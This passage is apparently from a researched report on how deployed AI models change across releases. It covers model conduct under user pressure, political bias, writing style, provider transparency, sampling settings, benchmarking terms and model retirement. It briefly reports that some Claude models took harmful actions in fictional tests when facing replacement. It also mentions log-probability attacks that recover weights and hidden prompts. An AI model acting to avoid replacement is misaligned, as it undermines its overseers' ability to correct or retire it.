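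The scenes don't all measure the same thing. On the doctor's note, 94% of the models' failures came in the first reply, before the user had applied any pressure. Wording affects the results here too. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) describes a test of three small models with 12 rewordings of the pressure. On average, the rewordings lowered the rate of giving way by 13 points for one model and 29 for another, which would change the gap between the two by about 16 points. The gap between Parikh's older and newer models was 20 points, so other scripts could make it much larger or smaller.

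How a model resists or gives way depends more on its developer. Parikh's judges looked for 17 kinds of behaviour, and six differed by developer after he corrected for the number of tests. The clearest difference was in how often models named the user's feelings while holding firm. The developer accounted for 59% of the variation between models, compared with about 16% when he shuffled the developers' names. The table shows one typical behaviour for each of four developers, as a share of all conversations.

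| Behaviour | Developer | First three scenes (all models) | Six later scenes (all models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds firm and names the user's feelings | Anthropic | 77% (41%) | 78% (49%) |
| Holds firm and warns of consequences | OpenAI | 16% (38%) | 28% (43%) |
| Holds firm and cites its own rules or nature | Google | 37% (12%) | 16% (6%) |
| Gives way and writes the improper document | Meta | 29% (5%) | 23% (11%) |

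Models that rarely give way have more chances to show the first three behaviours, which affects comparisons between developers. When we count only conversations in which the model held firm, developers' models still differed in naming feelings and giving warnings in both sets of scenes. The other two differences are less certain, because neither behaviour differed significantly between developers in the six later scenes. Meta also had only four models in each set.

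The later scenes complicate the claim that release date determines whether a model gives way, because results also varied by developer. Anthropic's models gave way in 7% of these conversations, OpenAI's in 38%, Google's in 44% and Meta's in 58%. Much of the difference came from one scene, in which a nursing student plans to drop out in the last semester to run an Etsy shop. All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way both times in this scene, and seven of them gave way in no other. In the published example, GPT-6 Sol warned the student twice, then apologised for dwelling on the risks. Parikh counts this as giving way but accepts that a reasonable person might respond the same way.

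### Politics and moral values

Studies of political bias have found a change that several developers share. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, set out a framework with five parts:

1. Use dated snapshots, so that each answer belongs to a known version.
2. Ask about political statements using several prompts.
3. Estimate each version's bias and test the differences between versions.
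4. Check whether results on different questionnaires are correlated.
5. Test how much the results depend on the role that the prompt gives the model.

They applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, collecting 4,000 answers. The newer models appeared less left-leaning but still gave progressive answers on personality questionnaires. *“Turning right”?* (2025) also found a shift to the right in more than 3,000 tests of ChatGPT versions, though the models remained left-leaning and libertarian overall. This fits the small rightward shift that *Changing Tunes* found across three developers' models.

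Model size could explain the shift to the right, but OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these GPT models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with the positions of German political parties and found that larger models leaned further left. If each new GPT model is larger than the last, size should have pushed the results to the left. But if a newer model is smaller, it could appear to have moved to the right even if nothing else about the training had changed.

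The questionnaires also test only a model's default answers. Statistics Views' *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, a plain-language summary of the framework paper, notes that the models could convincingly imitate particular political views when told to. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* adds that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a small part of everyday use. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge its models, but the objection is fair, because a shift on a questionnaire may not appear when someone asks for help with a speech.

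There is less evidence on moral values. Naser (2026) traced how they changed across released versions of 14 models, but Kaplan lists it among studies that do not report the smallest change they could detect. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) used 116 short moral stories and found that models from different developers differ systematically in how they weigh values such as care, loyalty and authority.

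*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines how the format of a yes-or-no question biases a model's moral judgments. The bias varied by developer and generation, but it did not rise or fall steadily across generations. It was strongest in the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and still substantial in the newest models.

### Writing style

In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) asked whether each model family keeps a recognisable style. They took essays that other researchers had collected from six models in 2024, then gave the same prompts to six models in 2026. Later changes to the 2024 services could not affect the essays already collected.

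For essays on health misinformation, they counted how often each model used 150 common words. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of word frequencies along which texts differ most. The main combination accounted for 37.6% of the variation and separated the two groups almost perfectly. All six models in the 2024 group scored between +5.3 and +10.8, and five in the 2026 group scored between −2.1 and −11.3. The exception was Mistral Nemo, at +4.6. It came out in mid-2024, so its style matches its release date even though its essays are from 2026.

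The older models wrote formal prose full of words such as "individuals" and "professionals". The newer ones were more direct and used "because", "but" and "real" more often. Rudnicka and Juzek concluded that generation predicted style better than family did. But only OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had models in both groups, which is little evidence for judging what persists within a family.

To check their method, they ran Mistral 7B again, and its overall style was close to that of the 2024 texts. But its rate of contractions, such as "don't" and "it's", was about a quarter higher than before. This gives a rough idea of how large a change in contractions has to be to mean anything:

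| Model | Contractions per million words |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 2024 texts | 2,956 |
| Mistral 7B, two repeat runs | 3,631 and 3,688 |
| GPT-4o | 1,085 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1,236 |
| Claude Haiku, 2024 texts | 2,550 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30,612 |

The 14% rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 Mini is smaller than the difference between runs of Mistral 7B, so it may just be variation between runs. Claude Haiku's twelvefold rise is far too large to dismiss in this way.

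How often a model used safety disclaimers depended more on its developer than on its release date. Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 46% of its essays with one, the highest rate of any model, while GPT-5.4 Mini did so in 0.2%. The rate rose across Claude releases and fell sharply across GPT releases. This fits Parikh's finding that developers differ in how their models warn and refuse, even as the models' everyday vocabulary changes together.

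### From a pattern to a cause

Many things change along with release date. Among the 54 models in Parikh's conduct study with both a release date and a capability score, the correlation between the two was 0.92. Newer models may give way less because they are more capable, or because developers have changed how they train all their models. The correlation between capability and giving way shrank from −0.64 to −0.23 when Parikh held release date constant, and the correlation between release date and giving way shrank from −0.67 to −0.10 when he held capability constant. Neither remaining correlation was statistically significant, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

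Default settings also differ between generations. Among 25 models in the one-word census that allow users to switch reasoning off, the average surprisal was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 without reasoning. That 0.56-bit difference from reasoning alone could account for much of the 0.82-bit fall in GPT models' scores between GPT-3.5, which has no reasoning phase, and GPT-6.1 Sol. Reasoning is a less likely explanation for resistance to "right?", since GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B resist it without a reasoning phase.

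Researchers usually test an old hosted model as its provider serves it today, which may not be how it behaved at release. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that one part of a model's bias halved over seven weeks while another part barely changed. The model's identifier stayed the same during that time, and reasoning was off. Comparing that model with its successor could therefore have given different results in different weeks.

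Comparing two releases comes closer to showing what caused a change when they share most of their history. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, two of the models behind deepseek-chat, both descend from the V3 base model. In the one-word census, V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in seven. V3.2's average surprisal was 3.23 bits, twice that of V3-0324. Parikh attributes the difference to training after the base model, because DeepSeek did not pre-train V3.2 from scratch. That rules out a new base model as the cause, but DeepSeek changed several things in the later training, and the census cannot show which ones contributed.

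For most lineages, outsiders do not know how much one release shares with the last. Developers may reuse data and training methods across releases, so 59 releases from six families are much weaker evidence than 59 independent models would be. A developer may also have trained newer models on a public test battery, which could improve their scores on it without changing their behaviour elsewhere.

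Users can still compare releases to learn what will change when they move from one version to another, but these comparisons are a weaker basis for predicting the next version. For example, on Parikh's six later scenes, every Anthropic model from the 4.5 generation onwards held firm in every conversation until Claude Opus 5.5, which gave way in three of its 12 conversations.

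## What do providers let outside researchers see and do?

To compare two releases, a researcher has to know which release gave each answer. With a closed model, the provider supplies that information, decides which settings outsiders can change, and writes the terms they have to accept before testing.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which rates companies on how much they disclose about changes to models already in use. It covers nine providers that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock, Together AI and Replicate, that serve models from several developers.

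One rater answered 29 questions about each provider, using only public documents and ordinary API access. Most were yes-or-no questions worth one point, such as whether the provider has a changelog. Numerical answers, such as the days of notice before a model's retirement, earned up to three points. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

The totals are of limited use to someone planning a study, because a point for a machine-readable changelog counts as much as a point for a snapshot that never changes. The counts for single questions are more useful:

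| What the provider does | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Documents a way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the one it evaluated | 0 |
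| Ties its content policy to a particular version | 0 |

Eight of the nine providers also keep public release notes, but only two of them point out changes that matter for safety. The notes cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in how an existing model behaves, which researchers studying a model over time most need to know about.

The rater backed the scores with more than 270 records, each with a link, a date and a quoted passage. The rater also searched for counterexamples whenever all nine providers scored zero on a question. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the providers independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have agreed. The scores measure only what companies disclose, so a provider with a low score may keep careful records that it does not publish.

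### From a safety report to the served model

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 to show where the link between a published evaluation and a live service breaks. Suppose an auditor wants to check whether the model still performs as well as OpenAI reported:

1. The auditor opens OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a 40-page report with safety scores by category for several variants.
2. The card refers to the tested systems as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. These are names for product lines, and the versions behind them change over time.
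3. The API offers dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI does not state in the card which snapshot produced the scores.
4. The auditor guesses and sends a request. The response includes a model name, but OpenAI supplies that name, and the auditor has no public means of checking the weights, system prompt and filters behind it.
5. The auditor looks for the content policy that applied to the tested system. OpenAI's policies cover the whole service, so the auditor cannot match a revision to a snapshot.
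6. The auditor considers running new tests, but OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking connected with competing systems.

The system card therefore cannot serve as the baseline for an outside study. If the auditor repeats the tests a year later and gets lower scores, the model may have changed, or OpenAI may have originally tested a different version.

Anthropic came closest to closing the gap between the model evaluated and the model customers use. It documents fixed identifiers and states in its Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards, so they do not describe the released model.

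Anthropic's zero for verification reflects a strict reading of the question, and a second rater might have scored it differently. The Scorecard's written definition requires only that an outsider can use public information to match an API response to the evaluation of the served snapshot. Opus 4.7 arguably meets that requirement for many of its results. Abraham and Bucknall gave no point because they also wanted proof that the served system is identical to the evaluated one, which an ordinary API response cannot provide.

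A researcher who switches hosts between waves may also change the content filters or the numerical precision without knowing it. Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves each model, such as a 4-bit format for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, but the other six hosts do not.

### The chat product

Researchers know least about consumer chatbots, the version that most people use. Seven of the nine providers run both an API and a comparable consumer chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for developers. Most companies also hide the chatbot's system prompt. Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few products whose developer publishes any part of it.

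Routing makes it even harder to know which model answered. Sampaio (2025), in *The invisible orchestrator*, describes how ChatGPT, starting with GPT-5, chooses a model for each request and decides whether to search the web. The choice may depend on things the user cannot see, such as how busy the servers are. Suppose a larger model answers 90% of test questions correctly and a smaller one 70%. If the service sends 60% of the questions to the larger model in March and 40% in June, the score falls from 82% to 78%, even though neither model has changed.

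The problem also affects researchers who never use a chatbot. Sampaio points out that NVivo, Atlas.ti and MAXQDA, three widely used programs for analysing interviews and other texts, now include features that run on GPT models. Two people using the same version of MAXQDA could get different results if the model behind it changed between their analyses.

Sampaio wants companies to provide frozen models for replication and a log of the route each request took. He concludes that replication has gone from difficult in practice to "impossible in principle". That is fair for the chat product but too strong for language model research in general, because researchers can keep open models, and he himself advises checking important findings on them.

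### Settings that researchers are losing

An API gives researchers more control than a chatbot does, but some of that control is disappearing. The cheapest kind of monitoring needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached in 2025 returned. Fireworks and Azure gave log probabilities for the five most likely tokens, xAI for the top eight, and the others for the top 20.

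Providers can also change the rules during a study. In September 2025, OpenAI began to block requests for fewer than 16 tokens from GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, but not on its own API. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, asking for 16 tokens instead of one would raise the yearly cost of hourly checks from 14 cents to about $1.70. The extra cost is trivial, but the old requests fail until somebody rewrites them, which leaves a gap in the record. A researcher who switches to OpenAI's own API to avoid the limit changes how they access the model partway through the series.

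According to Anthropic's *API versions*, the latest version of its API, 2026-10-21, returns an error on every model if a request sets the temperature, top_p or top_k. (The last two settings restrict sampling to the most probable tokens.) Researchers can still use an older version, because Anthropic preserves the inputs that each version accepts. But Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that even the older versions reject non-default values for Claude 4.7 and later models. Researchers can therefore change these settings only on older models, which Anthropic is gradually retiring.

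A routine software upgrade can trigger the change. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic released new versions of its programming libraries on the same day, and these use the new API version by default. If a researcher upgrades in the middle of a study, every request with a temperature setting will fail.

OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7 and returns an answer as usual instead of an error, so researchers might not notice that the setting had no effect. The gateway also used to ignore one of its settings for Claude's reasoning effort, but on 22 June 2026 it began passing that setting on to Claude 4.6 and newer models. A researcher who sent identical requests in May and July could have received answers based on different amounts of reasoning.

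Losing control of the temperature setting matters more for some studies than others. Researchers who measure how often a model refuses can sample repeatedly at the default temperature, which Miller prefers anyway. Those who used a low temperature in earlier waves cannot repeat the same test on newer Claude models, so any difference they find between old and new releases could come from the model, the change in sampling, or both.

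Border-input tracking is affected most, because it depends on a temperature near zero to magnify small changes. At a temperature of 1, it would take about 630,000 answers per wave to detect the earlier example's 0.01 change in a token's score with 80% power.

Researchers are also losing control over whether a model reasons before it answers. Users of Claude Opus 5.5 can adjust the reasoning effort but cannot turn reasoning off. In Kaplan's experiment, reasoning hid most of the effect of harmful training on a small model's answers, so outside researchers could miss a similar change in Opus 5.5.

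When a provider removes a setting, researchers also lose the ability to use it to undo the provider's later changes. In 2025 Anthropic changed the default top_p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99, which cut off more of the least likely tokens. Researchers could set it back to 0.999 to keep their waves of data collection comparable. With the new API version, they would not be able to reverse a similar change.

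### What the contracts forbid

Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Of the six, only Cohere names benchmarking in its terms, which forbid use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly cover benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

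Counting these restrictions together makes the barrier look more uniform than it is, because providers may never use a clause about competing products against a university. In the only case of enforcement that Abraham and Bucknall describe, Anthropic cut off its rival OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause in July 2025. They cite press reports that listed benchmarking among the concerns.

Even so, the provider's objection is a greater risk to a repeated study than to a single audit. A researcher who tests a model once has the data before the provider can object, but one who plans 24 monthly waves needs the provider to tolerate the study for two years, even if the results published along the way embarrass it.

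### The dispute over closed models in research

Michaelov and colleagues argue that closed models, as companies now offer them, are unsuitable for most research that tries to draw general conclusions about language models. They give three reasons, two of which came up earlier. A model may change between one use and the next (versioning), and outsiders cannot separate the model from the software around it (credit assignment).

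The third is the information restriction problem. A researcher can test whether a model has learned a grammatical rule by comparing the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and to a nearly identical incorrect one. A closed model returns only text, so the researcher has to ask it which sentence is correct, and this also tests how well the model answers questions about language. Asking a model how confident it is does not solve the problem, since a model has no direct access to its own output probabilities.

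Stronger conclusions require solving more of these problems. A researcher can, in principle, report how a closed model behaves after solving only the versioning problem. Comparing two language models also means separating each from its surrounding system. Explaining behaviour from the outside requires solving all three problems, and studying a model's internal workings requires its weights.

Michaelov and colleagues say that a provider could reduce the versioning problem by letting users choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period and giving trustworthy assurances about both. They knew of no provider that did all this. Anthropic's fixed identifiers partly meet the first condition, but outsiders still have to trust the company about which model each identifier refers to.

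They answer the objection that open-weight models are expensive and difficult to run by saying that many companies now host them cheaply, and that this resolves the versioning problem. The field study by Chauvin and colleagues contradicts the claim about versioning, since most of the suspected changes it reported affected open-weight models on hosted services.

Psychologists have reached similar conclusions about their own field. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers prioritise open models and standardise how they report their methods. *A Reporting Checklist for Large Language Models in Behavioural Science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues), published in *Nature Human Behaviour* by more than 70 researchers, presents a checklist called GUIDE-LLM. The checklist is for both studies that use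 a language model as a tool and studies of the models themselves.

How much an unstable model matters depends on how researchers use it. In *Don't black box your research*, an editorial in the journal *Patterns*, Alvarado and Hufton (2026) relay a test from a tutorial on reproducible research. If a model writes the analysis code and the researchers check and archive that code, others may be able to repeat the work after the model is gone. If the model processes the data itself, for instance by classifying images, archiving the code is not enough. Studies of how a model changes always fall into the second category, since the model's answers are the data.

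The strongest reason to study closed models anyway is that people use them. Michaelov and colleagues accept this and recommend studying deployed systems to learn how AI affects individuals and society. They also accept closed models as proof that something is possible. One harmful conversation shows that a product can produce such conversations, even if nobody can repeat the exchange a month later. The credit assignment problem also matters less in research on deployed systems, since a study of what ChatGPT tells voters is about the whole service.

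Providers restrict access partly because log probabilities can reveal trade secrets. Chauvin and colleagues cite research that used them to work out the size of a commercial model's internal layers and recover part of its weights, and another study that used them to reconstruct hidden prompts. Another reason is that competitors can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Claude Fable 5 has a separate refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests that Anthropic blocks under its terms against reverse engineering or duplicating a model's outputs.

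These reasons justify some restrictions better than others. A company can publish the date it changed a system prompt without revealing the prompt, and naming the snapshot behind a chatbot would not help anyone copy its weights. Companies have a stronger case for withholding log probabilities, because researchers have shown how to extract secrets from them.

### EU rules and proposals for disclosure

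The European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop general-purpose models to document them and meet transparency rules. It also requires monitoring after release. A Code of Practice adds measures on model documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall criticize these rules for often depending on words such as "material" or "substantial" change without clearly stating what counts. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning and offers little guidance on changes that require no training, such as a new system prompt, filter or routing rule.

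They propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a benchmark suite, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety battery, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large battery under an unchanged name | Update the documentation |
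| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, search system, routing policy, set of tools, reasoning budget or tokenizer | Log the change publicly within a fixed period |

In the Claude Code episode of spring 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning and added a length limit to the system prompt. Both would have counted as component changes, so users could have matched their complaints to the dates of the changes. Only a drift trigger could have caught the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because Anthropic did not know that it had changed anything. But Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the faults.

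Abraham and Bucknall give no final thresholds, which are difficult to choose. A threshold is of little use if the test battery cannot detect a change that small. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests, for example, could not reliably detect changes smaller than 11 to 23 points. Providers might also tune their systems to do well on the official battery while behaviour changed elsewhere. Rotating the tests or giving trusted outsiders secret ones would reduce that risk but not remove it. Abraham and Bucknall also expect companies to object to the cost, the extra exposure to audits and the loss of freedom to make quick changes. They answer that companies in aviation and medicine already have to disclose changes.

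Replicate, one of the seven hosts, identifies each version of a model by a content hash, a short code computed from the version's files that changes if the files do. A researcher can record the hash and request the same version months later. This is the best method Abraham and Bucknall found for keeping a version fixed, and it shows that a commercial service can offer one. But like logs, it depends on the provider's honesty, because the user has to trust the host to run the version that the hash identifies.

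Cryptography could remove the need for that trust. Chauvin and colleagues describe a system called zkLLM, which lets a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer. For a model with 13 billion weights, each proof takes several minutes, which is far too slow for a commercial service. A system called TOPLOC is much faster, but both systems work only if the provider cooperates.

To address the contractual limits, Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for academic research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The bar on commercial purposes could exclude companies that sell independent evaluations. Notifying the provider before testing could spoil a study, because a provider that knew which account was running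 the tests could treat it differently. A safe harbour would leave the technical limits in place, so a protected researcher still could not set the temperature on Claude Opus 5.5 or see which model ChatGPT had chosen.

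## What happens to a study when its model is retired?

Even with permission to test a model and control over its settings, a researcher can continue a study only as long as the provider serves the model. Providers publish retirement dates, so anyone can work out how long a snapshot lasts.

### Lifetimes and notice

The table shows the time from the date in a snapshot's name, or from its release date, to the day the name stops reaching the original model. Anthropic and OpenAI put a date in many of their snapshots' names, and Google gives release dates in *Gemini deprecations* and its release notes. OpenAI's older retirement dates come from an earlier version of its *Deprecations* list. The end date for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* by Releasebot, a service that republishes companies' announcements.

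| Snapshot | Date | End of service | Lifetime | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 40 months | 6 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 7 March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | 29 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
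| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 November 2025 | 9 March 2026 | under 4 months | 11 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | same day |

In the table, the lifetimes of OpenAI's models fall from 40 months to 16. Part of that fall arises because a model released in 2025 can already be on the list only if its life was short.

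In 2023 OpenAI kept old snapshots for only a few months, but for three years or more it continued to serve the two GPT-4 snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared. It shut down the March snapshot on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the June one's shutdown for 23 October. Nobody can now settle through OpenAI's API whether a different prompt would have restored the June snapshot's accuracy on prime numbers.

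For each active Claude model, Anthropic lists an earliest retirement date one year after release. After that year, a researcher can count on access only for the notice period. By early December 2026, the company had retired 11 snapshots from Claude 3 onwards, and only Haiku 3 had been available long enough for 24 monthly waves of data collection.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. It gave about six months for retirements it announced in January and June 2025, but every notice since December 2025 has been 60 to 62 days. That leaves time for about two more waves in a monthly study and possibly none in a quarterly one.

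OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, three months for specialised variants such as those behind the chat aliases, and as little as two weeks for previews. It can shorten these periods for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 and the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots on 14 January, half the six-month minimum, and its list of shutdowns gives no reason. OpenAI adds a shutdown date to the information its API returns about a model, so a study's software can check for one before every wave. Fine-tuned versions become unavailable when the model they were built on is shut down.

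### An error message or a different model

After Anthropic retires a model, its API returns a "not found" error for any request to that model. The study's data has a gap from that day, and the researcher knows from the error what caused it.

Google's Gemini API often sends requests for a retired model to a newer one. According to Google, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026, and requests for 3.5 Flash have gone to 3.6 Flash. Releasebot reports the same for Gemini 2.5 from 1 December, with requests for 2.5 Pro going to 3.8 Flash and requests for 2.5 Flash going to 3.5 Flash-Lite. It also reports that on 15 December Gemini 4 Carbon will replace Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October as its most capable model.

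Rerouting requests from a retired model to a newer one helps businesses by keeping their products working. For a study, it is worse than an error, because the study's software keeps recording answers under the old name and the new model's behaviour looks like drift in the old one. Google announces these changes, but a researcher has to read the announcements to find out.

Scarso and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro through its API in November 2025 and February 2026 and got the same score both times. Google defines a shutdown as the point when an endpoint is no longer available, but when it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, it redirected the name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A third wave of tests sent to that name in mid-March would have measured the newer model.

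The replacement may also belong to a different price tier. In June 2026 Google recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in December it sent requests for 2.5 Pro to a Flash model. Parikh's one-word census found a large gap between a Gemini Pro model and a cheaper Flash one, so a jump in the data on 1 December could be due to the change in tier as much as the change in generation.

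### Different dates at different hosts

A model can remain available after its retirement if another company, or another part of the same company, also serves it. Anthropic's retirement dates apply to the platforms it operates, while Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own.

Google retires even its own models differently on its two platforms. On Google Cloud, it blocks new access to a stable model one month before retirement, and later requests typically return an error. In mid-November 2026, the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported on Google Cloud, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had begun to reroute requests for both. A researcher could therefore have moved a study to Google Cloud, but this would have meant changing hosts partway through.

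These differences confuse customers too. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user found that Google Cloud's documentation gave a shutdown date of 20 October 2026 but the Gemini API's gave none, and asked whether this was a mistake or a policy. Retirement dates can also change, as when Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in September 2026, from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027.

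A provider can also close a model to new users before retiring it. On 18 September 2026, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models on its API to people who had actively used them before. A team already studying those models could continue, but an independent team that had not actively used them could no longer get access through the API to check the first team's results.

### Studies that nobody can repeat

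In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a family of code-writing models that many academic papers had relied on. After researchers objected, OpenAI let them apply for continued access.

Tim Johnson and Nick Obradovich lost access to the model they had used in one of their published studies when OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003. As Sarkar (2026) recounts in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, other people could still inspect their data and code, but nobody could send the prompts to the model again. In a 2024 comment in *Nature Communications*, Johnson and Obradovich argued for new ways of retiring AI systems that would preserve history and help research.

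Sarkar's own study lost its models faster. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, he ranked eight models by how consistently they recovered the structure of a prompt, such as its rules and conditions. All were open models on one commercial host. When he queried the host again on 17 August, it had withdrawn four of the eight, including the second-ranked model. The host had withdrawn ten of fifteen models if we include those he had tried without success or considered as substitutes. It removed three of the ten on 16 June and the other seven on 15 July.

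The retirements also stopped Sarkar from tracing a mistake. An earlier version of the study had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, were inaccessible. He later noticed that his software stopped waiting after 60 seconds and recorded slow answers as failed connections. Models that reason at length could easily have exceeded that limit. By then the host no longer served the models that had failed, so he could not confirm the cause, and he withdrew the claim.

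He could still correct much of the analysis because he had saved 293 raw outputs. He used them to recalculate how the answers varied and to compare the answers with the correct structures, without sending any new requests. He writes that half the paper would be impossible to check if he had kept only the summary scores.

These were open models, so their weights may still be available even where the endpoints are gone. A laboratory with a copy of Gemma 3 12B, the model in second place, could run it today, but it could not be sure of reproducing the host's version, because Sarkar could not verify which weights or settings had produced the answers he collected. The largest model he ranked has 675 billion weights, and few laboratories have the hardware to run it.

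### How quickly researchers move on

Researchers also stop using models that are still available. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them. GPT-4.1 mini classified 22,504 of those papers as using a model in their methods rather than only mentioning it.

She defines a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stays at or above half its peak. To reduce noise, she fits a curve to each model's yearly counts and measures the peak and lifespan from that. For 57 of the models, the curve rose and then fell. Each later release year went with a lifespan about 23% shorter and a peak that came 27% sooner:

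lifespan of a model released k years later = original lifespan × 0.77ᵏ

Over three years, the factor compounds to 0.77³, or about 0.46, so if models from 2020 typically stayed above half their peak for four years, those from 2023 would do so for less than two. The average time to reach the peak fell from 4.0 years for models from 2019 to 1.5 years for models from 2023.

The data stop at the end of 2025, so a 2023 model's peak could be measured only if it came early. This somewhat exaggerates the trend. But only five of the 62 models lacked a measurable peak, and the result held when Trišović changed the minimum age for including a model.

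She measured models' use in papers, not their availability, and the two seem only loosely connected. After she accounted for release year, open models did not last noticeably longer than closed ones, even though providers cannot take away downloaded copies. Retirement is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that useful lives are shortening. A researcher can study a saved open model for ten years, but others may have lost interest in it after two.

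OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat this study's classification through the company's API.

### Preserved weights and usable models

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models it uses heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that retiring models is a loss to research. Another was safety, because some Claude models had taken harmful actions in fictional test scenarios when faced with replacement and given no other recourse. The most speculative reason was that retirement might matter to the models' own welfare.

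Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models. The company did not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

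If Anthropic uses the same protocol each time, the interviews could become a small longitudinal study of successive Claude models. Outsiders would need to see the transcripts, but Anthropic has promised only to preserve them. The answers would also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that context can bias them. If an interviewer tells one model about its popularity and another about its faults, their answers may differ because of what they were told.

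Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole retirement process. The company kept it available to all paying users in the Claude app and by request on the API, and said it intended to approve requests liberally. Because the model's interview answers expressed an interest in sharing its reflections, Anthropic also gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Staff reviewed its essays but did not edit them.

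Anthropic made no such commitment for other models. The weights of Claude Opus 4.1 still exist, but researchers outside the company cannot use them. Preservation only makes later access possible, and Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

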